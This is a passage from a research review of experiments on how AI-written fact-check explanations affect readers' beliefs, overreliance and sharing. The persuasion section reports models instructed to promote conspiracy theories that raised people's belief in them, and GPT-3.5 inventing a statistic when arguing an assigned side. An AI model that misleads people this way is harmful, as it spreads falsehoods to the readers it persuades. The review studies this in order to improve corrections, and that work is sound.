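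Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking*, showed 180 people 12 political headlines with a "true" or "false" label. One group saw only the label. The other five also saw a mock-up explanation: one of three kinds of chart showing how much each word contributed to the verdict, a set of social media comments, or excerpts from other news articles. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with the verdict or would share the story, but they made people's judgements more alike.

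Lim and Perrault interpret this uniformity as a sign that people relied on the explanations. They may be right, but readers who understood good evidence would also converge. Because the labels were always correct, the experiment cannot distinguish reliance from understanding. Only the news excerpts gave readers anything like the reasons in a written fact-check. A chart of influential words may help an engineer understand a program, but it gives a reader no grounds for believing a headline.

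In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rate eight news articles before and after seeing a truthfulness score from what seemed to be an AI system. The researchers had prepared the scores themselves and made two of the eight wrong. A third of the participants saw only the score, a third also saw highlighted passages and a readability rating, and a third saw a short explanation written by people.

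With the system's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the system's own 75%, while the journalists' accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the level of experts, because they found no significant difference between crowdworkers and journalists who had read explanations. But only ten journalists were in that group, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Crowdworkers and journalists who saw no explanations didn't differ significantly either. A more relevant test would compare crowdworkers who saw explanations with crowdworkers who saw only the score.

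Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, almost certainly report the same experiment as the 2024 paper. Both papers report recruiting 600 people and excluding 167, and they give identical test statistics for several comparisons, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Their conclusions differ, with the 2025 paper stating that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can lead to overconfidence. In both papers, readers found the system more useful and understandable when it gave explanations, and the 2024 paper adds that they trusted it more. These results show that readers approved of the system more, but the evidence that their accuracy also improved is weak.

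Explanations may help more when they accompany warnings. According to Schmitt and colleagues' summary, Epstein and colleagues (2022) found that explanations made warnings about fake news more effective, as measured by what people would share, without increasing people's stated trust in the warnings. According to He and colleagues, the explanations gave details of how the warnings were generated. Such details differ from reasons why a particular claim is false, so the result is weak evidence about the short explanations that fact-checking systems write.

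### Arguments for both sides

One proposed remedy for overreliance is to have the model argue for and against each claim and let readers decide. Si and colleagues tried this with one of their five groups. When GPT-3.5's ordinary verdict was wrong, this group judged 56% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for readers who saw the ordinary explanation. When the ordinary verdict was right, the group did worse than those readers, at 73% compared with 87%.

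By the same calculation, readers judge claims more accurately with ordinary explanations than with two-sided ones once the model is right more than 60% of the time. Two-sided explanations were also no better than the passages. They may have reduced overreliance mainly because readers in this group were not told which side GPT-3.5 favoured. The experiment didn't test explanations that set out both sides and then gave a verdict, which might work differently.

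A language model can write a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time for wins. GPT-3.5's argument for the claim gave his rank as third, and its argument against gave the correct rank, fifth. Both texts cited Wikipedia, and a reader who didn't know the answer could only guess which one contained the invented fact. About 42% of readers' stated reasons were that one side seemed more convincing. In another 27% of cases, the two sides agreed because GPT-3.5 had not argued for its assigned side.

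Requiring a model to argue each side differs from having it list the conflicting evidence it has found, as in the face mask example, where there is real evidence on both sides. When a claim is plainly true or false, the model has to make up an argument for the wrong side.

### Letting readers see the evidence

Another remedy is to show the source passages beside the explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, when the explanation was wrong, readers given both were right about 43% of claims, compared with 35% for readers given only the explanation and 54% for those given only the passages. In their introduction, Si and colleagues call the improvement over the explanation alone a significant reduction in overreliance, but it was not statistically significant. Readers given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently looked at the passages, yet the explanation still seems to have influenced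 them.

*Show me the evidence*, published in January 2026, reports more hopeful results. The researchers showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B (a mid-sized open model), the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

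For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers had planned to ask whether the claim was true, but in trial sessions people read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

| | Explained the verdict | Explained the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
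| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong predictions. In all three groups, people used right predictions 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so explanations could still have a small effect on overreliance. But it found nothing like the drop to 35% accuracy in Si and colleagues' experiment.

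Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%, more than any other sources of information. Those who had an explanation opened less of the evidence, presumably because the explanation already told them enough. Opening less evidence saved effort without making them noticeably more gullible, at least with two short documents. One participant wrote that the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

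The researchers think people evaluated the predictions well because they had access to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. Half the verdicts participants saw were wrong, which probably made them more suspicious. The evidence was also unusually easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* reports that in a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people opened a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time.

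Kim and colleagues still found less overreliance when answers listed sources, and inconsistencies in an explanation also made people more careful. But the researchers had chosen sources with correct, high-quality information. If few people open the links, the links may mainly make the answer look trustworthy or remind people that they could check it. This would be harmless with good sources, but respectable-looking links could also make a wrong explanation more convincing.

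Participants in *Show me the evidence* had a similar weakness. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so some participants tried to guess the sources' quality and treated statistics as a sign of credibility. Seeing the evidence therefore helps readers only as far as they can evaluate it.

### Telling readers that the system is unsure

A system could also show a certainty score with each prediction. In *Show me the evidence*, people used 63% of the predictions with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it. They paid attention to the score, but a score is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and the researchers had made confident predictions wrong as often as unconfident ones.

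Explaining the uncertainty in words did not help significantly either, perhaps because the explanations were hard to follow. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model rated it false with a certainty of 31%, which a reader could easily take to mean the claim was probably true. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases from the evidence that matched or contradicted the claim and described how each raised or lowered the model's certainty. The ordinary explanation gave the actual reason: the claim came from a quotation with its second half missing, and a windmill on a good site can generate that much energy in three years or less.

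Uncertain answers from ChatGPT made DeVerna and colleagues' participants more likely to believe false headlines and to share them. In the researchers' example, the answer was that something is possible but that ChatGPT has no information on whether it happened. A sceptical reader may well take "possible" as a reason to believe the headline. In the two experiments with GPT-5.1, by contrast, the label "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points. It also lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in one experiment but raised it by 0.19 in the other. People seem to interpret uncertainty differently depending on the wording and on what they already believe, so a system that declines to give a verdict may still change their beliefs.

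### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model | Verdicts that were not correct | Comparison | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 22% | Claim only, or passages | True or false |
| DeVerna and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 | 48%, mostly "unsure" | Headline only | Accurate or not, or whether to share |
| Lim and Perrault | Mock-up | None | Bare verdict | Accuracy and willingness to share |
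| Schmitt and colleagues | Simulated | 25% | Bare score | Truthfulness |
| *Show me the evidence* | Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | Verdict with evidence | Use the prediction or research further |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.1 with search | 9% to 20% | The same people beforehand | Trust |

The figures for overreliance measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. When the model was wrong, 65% of Si and colleagues' readers gave the wrong answer, while only 36% of those in *Show me the evidence* used the prediction. Si and colleagues' readers had to choose between true and false, so a doubtful reader with no other information might as well follow the model. Some would surely have chosen to do more research if they could. On a real platform, people can also ignore a claim or suspend judgement, so the 65% figure probably overstates how many would end up firmly believing the error.

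Whether readers do better than the system also depends on which claims it gets wrong. Schmitt and colleagues' crowdworkers did better than the system they used, whereas Si and colleagues' readers did worse than theirs. Schmitt and colleagues had assigned their two wrong scores to articles that were clearly true or clearly fake, so that people could spot the mistakes. In Si and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 made its mistakes on claims that unaided readers got right only 49% of the time. People can correct a system's mistakes on claims they find easy, but the mistakes a system makes on its own tend to be on claims that people also find hard.

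Claim difficulty also affects how much a correct verdict can add. Readers knew little about FoolMeTwice's Wikipedia trivia and had no stake in it, so they could learn a lot from a correct verdict and had little reason to reject it. With political headlines, people often have an opinion before they read the fact-check. This may be why correct "false" labels from ChatGPT changed so little in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, and why a break-even point calculated from trivia did not predict the result.

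### Persuasion towards falsehood

So far, the wrong explanations have mostly been accidents. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone tells a model to mislead. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model and rated their belief again. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

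| Model | Change in belief when told to argue against | Change when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The models were not consistently better at changing average beliefs when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a conspiracy theory. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for a conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it. However, a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found higher ratings for the model that argued against the conspiracy. Debunking also produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment,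 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, and 7% moved that far towards one.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracies and barely affected debunking. The share of its statements in favour of conspiracies that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. Often it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect it had without the accuracy instruction. Based on these figures, a little over half of the reduction came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed.

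Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points. A model can mislead with true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and people who check explanations sentence by sentence can miss this. The extract that reported deaths "following" vaccination had the same problem.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but only one of the four newest models tested did. After standard GPT-4o had promoted a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false statements lowered belief by 15 points, to slightly below where it had started. Everyone in this experiment received the correction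 immediately, which would rarely happen elsewhere.

The effects on what people were willing to share were less symmetric. In the final experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share of people willing to post in support of their theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22. Promoting the theory increased supportive posts by at most 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. So an explanation may leave someone believing a falsehood without making them spread it, and a good one may prevent sharing even in people it doesn't convince. However, the experiment measured stated intentions, and each conversation contained about a dozen checkable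 statements, far more than a short explanation does.

### Judging new claims without help

An explanation could also teach readers something that helps them judge later claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items on their own.

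Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it 81% of the time. But over the month, their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15 points from the first session to the last. Almost all of this decline was in recognising fake items.

Rani and colleagues attribute the decline at least partly to dependence on the AI or to fatigue. These causes cannot be separated because the experiment had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. The later items may also have been harder, or people may have lost interest by the third session. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 7 points over the month, which could be chance. This makes lasting damage less likely than a temporary effect within each session. Still, after three sessions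 of detailed explanations, there was no sign that people had learned to detect fakes by themselves.

The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants never had a reason to doubt it. Its 21-point benefit is therefore larger than a real system would achieve, and participants got no practice in noticing mistaken explanations.

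## Experiments on what an explanation should say and how

Where researchers have separated the verdict from the reasons, the verdict has usually had the larger effect on readers. To find out whether better reasons would add more, researchers vary one or two features of a correction, such as its length, sources or tone, and compare the results. They mostly use correct verdicts, so they learn how to make accurate corrections more effective. The same techniques may well make wrong corrections more effective too.

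### A label, a sentence or a paragraph

*Is Explanation the Cure?* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared a bare warning with a one-sentence explanation. In the study, 215 Americans rated eight political claims from PolitiFact, half of them false, and then saw the claims again. One group saw nothing new. For the other two groups, the false claims came with a stop sign, followed by either a warning or a sentence from GPT-4 that had to say what change of wording would make the claim correct. For a claim about an oil spill, the sentence might have been: "If we were to say 'largest well blowout' instead of 'last major spill', the claim would be correct." Everyone then rated the claims again, and once more about a day later.

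| Claims rated correctly | Before | Straight after | About a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, nothing added | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| False claims, warning | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| False claims, GPT-4 sentence | 41% | 77% | 69% |
| True claims, group with nothing added | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| True claims, warning group | 33% | 52% | 49% |
| True claims, sentence group | 35% | 44% | 40% |

Compared with the group that saw nothing new, the warning improved accuracy on false claims by 34 points and the one-sentence explanation by 38. The two did not differ significantly, either immediately or a day later. Both effects are probably somewhat inflated, because Hsu and colleagues excluded people in these two groups who said they hadn't noticed any warning or explanation.

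However, accuracy on true claims, which carried no mark in any group, rose by 19 points in the warning group and only 9 in the sentence group. Averaged over true and false claims, people who saw warnings ended up slightly more accurate (62%) than people who saw sentences (about 61%). Readers of the warnings seem to have inferred that claims without a stop sign were true. That was a good inference in this experiment, but it would mislead them on a platform where most claims are unchecked.

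So the sentence did not help enough here to justify including it. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the stop sign may have drawn attention away from the text. The pattern they gave GPT-4 may also be to blame, since it identifies the wrong words without giving any evidence. A sentence that gave evidence might have helped more.

The benefit of giving a reason may also take more than a day to appear. Flynn and Li summarise an experiment in which Ullrich Ecker and colleagues showed people claims as mock tweets, followed by either a "true" or "false" tag or a short refutation with the correct facts. The tags and refutations reduced belief in false claims equally after a day, but the refutations had the larger effect after a week. The suggested explanation is that people forget the tag while the claim still feels familiar, whereas a fact gives them something else to remember. Flynn and Li do not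 give the size of the difference, so it is hard to say how much more the refutations helped.

More detail in a correction seems to make little difference to people who intend to share a false story. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) tested corrections on 2,228 people who had said they would share one. Each person received a correction that was either direct or hedged, and either simple or detailed. Neither directness nor detail made much difference to whether people would reply to the correction or accept it. People who scored higher on analytic thinking and open-mindedness accepted more of the corrective information, whatever its style.

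Explanations may be most useful when misinformation seems credible, because readers who already find a post absurd don't need a reason to reject it. In *Reducing Misinformation Credibility*, Mena (2025) found that explanations could strengthen warning labels on misinformation whose message seemed credible. The explanations also helped people remember which fact-checker had issued the warning.

Much longer corrections can work better than a plain denial. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American presidential election. Each person described a specific belief, and in some conversations an AI system fact-checked it and tailored its arguments to either the person's information or their values. Both kinds of conversation reduced confidence in the belief, compared with a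 control conversation and with a simple statement that the belief was incorrect.

This is good evidence that labels can be improved on, but it doesn't show that a longer text would do better. The conversations were longer and more detailed than the statement, addressed exactly what the person had said, and let the person reply. Of these features, a short explanation written once for all readers can copy only the detail. Tailoring to people's values did no better than tailoring the information, which suggests that moral appeals did not explain the conversations' advantage.

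None of these experiments compared a sentence of evidence with a paragraph of the same kind of evidence. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) used corrections of about 560 words in one experiment and about 65 in two others, but on different topics and with different people. So far, the support for adding a sentence or two of fact comes from what readers remembered after a week, and any benefit from adding a paragraph is mostly a guess.

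### Repeating the claim and choosing the order

Writers of corrections used to worry that repeating a false claim would make it more familiar and therefore more believable. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tests this on people who had never seen the claim. Their average belief rating was 4.39 if they saw a fact-check that repeated the claim and 4.38 if they didn't. Among people who had already seen the claim, the average was 3.86 with the fact-check and 4.81 without it. The fact-check therefore reduced belief among people who had seen the claim and did not measurably increase it among those who hadn't.

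Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested putting the myth before the facts, putting the facts before the myth, and giving the facts alone. There are reasonable arguments for each. People tend to remember what they read last, which favours ending on the facts. They also interpret later information in light of what they read earlier, which favours starting with the facts. Leaving out the myth avoids making it familiar.

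Whether a correction started with the myth or the facts hardly mattered in two experiments. In the first, 588 Americans read a misleading article about climate science and then a long correction. On a five-point scale of accurate beliefs, they averaged 3.54 with the myth first, 3.64 with the facts first and 3.50 with the facts alone. The myth-first group did worse on one question, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Its average estimate was 77%, compared with 89% for the facts-first group and 88% for the facts-only group. The correct answer, given in the text, was 97%. The second experiment, with 1,002 students on an online course about climate science denial, found no difference between the two orders.

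The other two experiments used short corrections of myths about alcohol, flu, the brain, animals and hypnotism. One tested 197 students either one or three weeks after they read the corrections. This time, putting the myth first worked slightly better than putting the facts first. The published test statistics imply that a myth-first correction lowered belief by about 0.9 standard deviations compared with no correction, while the order made a difference of about 0.2. (The standard deviation here measures how much the effect varied from person to person.) Including the facts in either order therefore gives most of the benefit.

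Whether corrections appear alongside true statements may matter more. Some students read only corrections of myths about a topic. One to three weeks later, they believed true statements about that topic less than true statements about a topic they had read nothing about. They had apparently learned that claims of this kind tend to be false. Swire-Thompson and colleagues think the test situation may have produced this effect. But many automated systems explain only false claims, and if the effect is real, their readers could become more suspicious of true claims on the same subjects.

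This seems to contradict Hsu and colleagues' result that warnings on false claims made people more confident in true ones. The results may differ because Hsu and colleagues' participants had already seen the true claims without a stop sign, alongside false claims that had one. The students first saw the true statements in the test, so they couldn't infer anything from the absence of a label.

### Evidence, suspicious wording and the speaker's record

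An explanation can present the evidence or point to signs that a claim is unreliable. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a preregistered experiment with 291 Americans, who saw headlines in simulated social media posts. One group saw fact-checks that referred to information contradicting the post, another saw fact-checks that flagged suspicious or unusual wording, and a third got no reason. Participants understood the evidence-based explanations better than those based on wording. They also preferred having some explanation to having none, according to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026).

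Liao and colleagues' main outcome was trust in the fact-checker, so their experiment can't show which approach helped people judge the headlines better. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, measured accuracy but did not test explanations that present evidence. They had GPT-4o write two or three sentences about each PolitiFact claim. Some explanations covered the claim's wording, including features such as emotional language and vague pronouns. Others covered its social context, which included the speaker's job, party and past ratings, and where the speaker made the claim. Some people saw both kinds, which either agreed or pointed to opposite verdicts. The researchers left out the verdict, so readers had to reach their own.

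In the first of two experiments, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19.

| What readers saw | Correct | Usefulness, rated from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 58% | – |
| Reasons from the wording | 73% | 4.39 |
| Reasons from the social context | 71% | 4.55 |
| Both, agreeing | 85% | 5.74 |
| Both, conflicting | 61% | 4.84 |

People found conflicting explanations significantly more useful than either kind alone, even though they judged claims at least 10 points less accurately with them.

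People who saw agreeing explanations judged 85% of claims correctly, but they seem to have mostly been following the explanations. Only one pattern among the 41 people in this group fits the published average (85.06%) and standard deviation (5.02 points): 33 got seven of the eight claims right, eight got six right, and nobody got all eight. If each person had had an 85% chance of judging each claim correctly, about a quarter would have had a perfect score. Probably both explanations supported the wrong verdict on one of the claims, and everyone believed them.

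Across Gong and colleagues' larger set of claims, GPT-4o's verdict was correct for only 44% of the claims on which its two explanations agreed, compared with 87% of those on which they conflicted. The experiment must have used a more favourable selection of claims, or people could hardly have reached 85%. Gong and colleagues recommend giving priority to explanations that agree. If a designer followed this advice by hiding the conflicts, the system would be most persuasive on the claims that, on these figures, it more often got wrong.

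A more basic problem with both kinds of reason is that neither bears directly on whether the claim is true. A statement can be emotional, or calm and precise, whether or not it is true. Gong and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the pandemic having "deeply shaken our world", which an analysis of wording might call misleading. A speaker's record is better evidence, but it concerns the speaker's other claims. One participant explained a decision by writing that "bragging from a political person is usually not true". That rule is sensible for someone with no other information, but it would also lead readers to reject accurate statements by politicians. Someone who learns that nine other cities charge higher bus fares has a reason that applies to the claim itself.

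Giving the correct fact in place of the false one has somewhat better support. The refutations in Ecker and colleagues' experiment did this, as did all of Swire-Thompson and colleagues' corrections. It is less clear whether readers also benefit from learning how a claim misleads, for instance by cherry-picking a bad quarter. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' long climate corrections described techniques for casting doubt on science, but every group read about these techniques, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of describing them.

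### Sources, summaries and rating scales

Readers often look for a source, as some did in *Show me the evidence*, but naming one does not necessarily make them trust a fact-check more.

*Designing and Evaluating Presentation Strategies for Fact-Checked Content* (Hettiachchi, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested two sets of additions to full fact-checking articles. One set, meant to make the articles more credible, added a list of sources, the author's photograph and qualifications, and the organisation's accreditation. The other, meant to make them easier to use, added a short summary at the top, sub-headings, and a graphic showing the verdict. Seventy-six people each read eight articles with one set, the other, both or neither, and then reported whether the fact-checkers had found the claim true or false.

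Each set raised the share of correct answers from 82.9% to 89.1%. Without the additions, people misreported the verdict about one time in six, even though they had the whole article. This supports stating the verdict plainly, but it doesn't show which addition helped, because Hettiachchi and colleagues tested them in groups of three. They also measured only whether people understood the verdict, not whether they believed it.

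The additions intended to increase credibility did not raise the articles' credibility ratings, which averaged 4.89 on a six-point scale with them and 4.96 without. Perhaps most readers already trusted articles that looked professional. Naming sources might do more for the credibility of an unfamiliar automated system, but that would need a separate test.

The evidence on graphics is also mixed. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a rating scale made corrections of non-political claims more effective. They also describe an analysis of 30 studies in which fact-checks with such visual cues had weaker effects than those without. Both findings could be right, since a scale may help people understand a verdict but also annoy those who dislike it. In a short explanation, the word "false" may be enough without a graphic.

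A source's political side can affect how well a correction works. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans political falsehoods followed by AI verdicts that cited a source from the reader's own side, the other side or a third party. Corrections worked better when the falsehood favoured the reader's side and the cited source was also from that side. A source that speaks against its own interest is hard to dismiss as biased. To use this finding, a system would need to know each reader's politics, or cite sources from both sides and hope that readers notice the one they trust, an approach Zhu and colleagues did not test.

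### The apparent author and the tone

Liao and colleagues also told some participants that an AI system had checked the posts and others that people had. On average, participants trusted both equally. They assumed that an algorithm was more objective and precise than a person, which raised their trust, but also that it lacked human judgement, which lowered it. Readers understand evidence-based explanations best but least expect a machine to get them right. These explanations were more likely to bring to mind the stereotype that machines lack judgement, because people thought that weighing evidence from several sources was a job for humans.

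Other experiments give different answers. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) had 480 people evaluate fact-checks on health and social topics. Participants rated fact-checks attributed to AI lower in quality than those attributed to humans, but attributing them to humans and AI together improved the ratings. A study described by CU Boulder (2026) found that AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, though mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

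These results don't necessarily conflict, because trust, perceived quality and belief are different outcomes. A reader may think an AI fact-check is mediocre and still change their mind because of it. The one result on belief favours AI for some readers, so the results don't show that people will ignore a correction because they know a machine wrote it.

A conversational tone can make people trust falsehoods. In Liao and Sundar, *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. Each asked one question and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. The more conversational assistant seemed more credible because people were less inclined to think of it as a machine without judgement. One of the false answers, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was that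 ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people were warned about the answer or could check it. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and some had none of these. The icon alone did not help. People who clicked a button found the information less credible, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked. Part of the difference in the optional group may be because suspicious people were more likely to click. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking made people better at telling true answers from false ones or just warier.

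Similarly, Yazan (2026) found that a warm conversational style made people agree more often with a chatbot that was wrong, even though they could look things up. Whether they looked things up depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer. Those who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search did not.

A friendly tone might also help people accept right answers, which would be useful when they start out believing a falsehood. But a system usually uses the same tone whether it is right or wrong, so readers can't use it to judge the claim. Until the system is almost always right, a neutral tone seems safer for short explanations.

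### How long corrections last

Corrections tend to lose some of their effect over time. Hsu and colleagues' participants lost roughly a fifth of their improvement on false claims within about a day, with little difference between warnings and explanations. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' students believed corrected myths more after three weeks than after one, though still less than uncorrected myths. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) ran eight experiments during the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. They also found that fact-checks made beliefs more accurate and that the effect faded but did not disappear.

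A correction can also come before the falsehood, which researchers call pre-bunking. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports an experiment by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology. Before the 2024 election, 4,293 registered voters each read an article promoting one of five rumours, on subjects such as voter fraud and election hacking. The researchers had adapted the articles from real ones on Breitbart, a right-wing news site. Some voters first read a short AI-generated article that warned about the rumour and gave accurate information. Others first read about remote work and city planning.

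Confidence in the rumour rose by an average of 0.43 points on a ten-point scale among people who had read about city planning, and fell slightly among those who had read the warning. The benefit was smaller a week later but still present. An effect of about half a point is modest, but people read the persuasive article last, so the warning had to work against a direct argument for the rumour. Once experts had refined the instructions, articles straight from the AI system were no less effective than those that people had also reviewed, so a system can prepare a warning as soon as a rumour appears. People may still need to check the facts, because the experts had supplied the system with trusted ones.

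No study here followed people for more than about three weeks after a short written correction, except perhaps the election experiments. None of the studies tested what happens when people see the same falsehood repeatedly, as they do on social media. In that case, repeating the correction each time might matter more than its wording.

### Politics and health

Political identity affects whether people understand a fact-check. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, participants tended to report the verdict more accurately when the article was about a politician from the other side. Democrats, for example, did better with articles about Republicans and Australian Liberals than with those about Democrats and Australian Labor politicians. Participants only had to say what the article had concluded, so they could answer correctly even if they disagreed with the verdict. Some may have read unwelcome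 verdicts less carefully or answered with their own opinion.

In Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, the people most convinced of election fraud changed their beliefs the most, so strong believers may not be the hardest to persuade. However, people near the top of a scale also have the most room to move down, and unusually extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time anyway. Changing a specific belief may not change someone's politics, either. Coppock and colleagues found that fact-checks had only very small effects on attitudes.

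Of the studies here, only Gong and colleagues' second experiment directly compares health claims with political ones. In it, 231 people judged claims about either COVID-19 or politics. They saw reasons based on the wording and reasons based on the social context, one after the other, in either order.

| What readers saw | COVID-19: correct | Politics: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 48% | 56% |
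| Wording, then agreeing context | 74% | 70% |
| Context, then agreeing wording | 69% | 78% |
| Wording, then conflicting context | 32% | 29% |
| Context, then conflicting wording | 35% | 22% |

For both subjects, explanations that agreed helped people, while those that conflicted left their accuracy far below chance. Gong and colleagues write that conflicting explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, which understates a fall to 22%. Some of the fall may be due to the claims themselves, because those with conflicting signals are probably harder to judge.

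If agreement and conflict were equally common, readers with explanations would judge about 52% of the COVID-19 claims and 50% of the political ones correctly. Compared with having no explanation, that is slightly better for COVID-19 and somewhat worse for politics. The gap fits the expectation that health claims are easier to correct, but it depends on one small experiment, a particular choice of claims, and reasons that contained no evidence. COVID-19 had also become a partisan subject in the United States, so it is a poor stand-in for health in general. Readers might respond quite differently to explanations about a myth on alcohol and sleep, which few people believe for political reasons.

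### One health claim explained in three ways

"Alcohol promotes sleep" was one of the myths in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments. Their correction contains enough material for explanations of several lengths. A brief one for a social media feed could read:

> "Alcohol promotes sleep." False. It may help you fall asleep, but you will sleep less deeply and wake more often.

A fuller version adds details and a place for the source:

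> "Alcohol promotes sleep." This is false. A drink before bed may help you fall asleep, but it disrupts REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. After that, you sleep unusually lightly and wake several times. The more you drink, the worse this gets. Source: [name of a medical body, with a link to its evidence].

A chatbot might put it like this:

> "Alcohol promotes sleep"? I can see why people think so, as a nightcap really can help you drop off! Sadly, it's false, and the rest of your night pays for it. You'll sleep less deeply and wake up more. Want to make sure I've got this right? [Button: check the evidence]

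The experiments support some of these choices better than others:

- Repeating the claim: all three versions do this, and *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* gives no sign that it backfires.
- Starting with the claim: Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a small advantage for this order after one to three weeks, but none immediately.
- Using the plain word "false": the warning alone produced most of the benefit in Hsu and colleagues' experiment. Whether the verdict should come before the reasons, as in the brief and fuller versions, is untested here.
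- Saying what alcohol does instead: Ecker and colleagues' refutations, which supplied the correct facts, outlasted bare tags after a week.
- Admitting that alcohol may help people fall asleep: this is untested. It belongs there for the sake of fidelity, and readers who have noticed the effect themselves might otherwise reject the whole explanation.
- Adding REM sleep and the effect of drinking more: Swire-Thompson and colleagues' correction had these details and worked, but they compared it with no correction, not with a shorter one.
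- Naming a medical source: a list of sources was part of a set of additions that helped Hettiachchi and colleagues' readers understand the verdict. Its effect on belief in a health claim is untested here.
- Chatting: Liao and Sundar found that this makes false health answers more credible. They did not test true ones.
- Offering a button: people who clicked one gave less credence to false answers, whereas a warning icon made no difference.

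The brief version fits the evidence best where space is short. The fuller version gives a doubtful reader more to check, so it is worth putting one click away, but it would take an experiment to show that its extra 30 or so words change what anyone believes. The chatbot's button would be worth adding to either version, without the chatbot's manner.

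## Interviews and surveys of fact-checkers and readers

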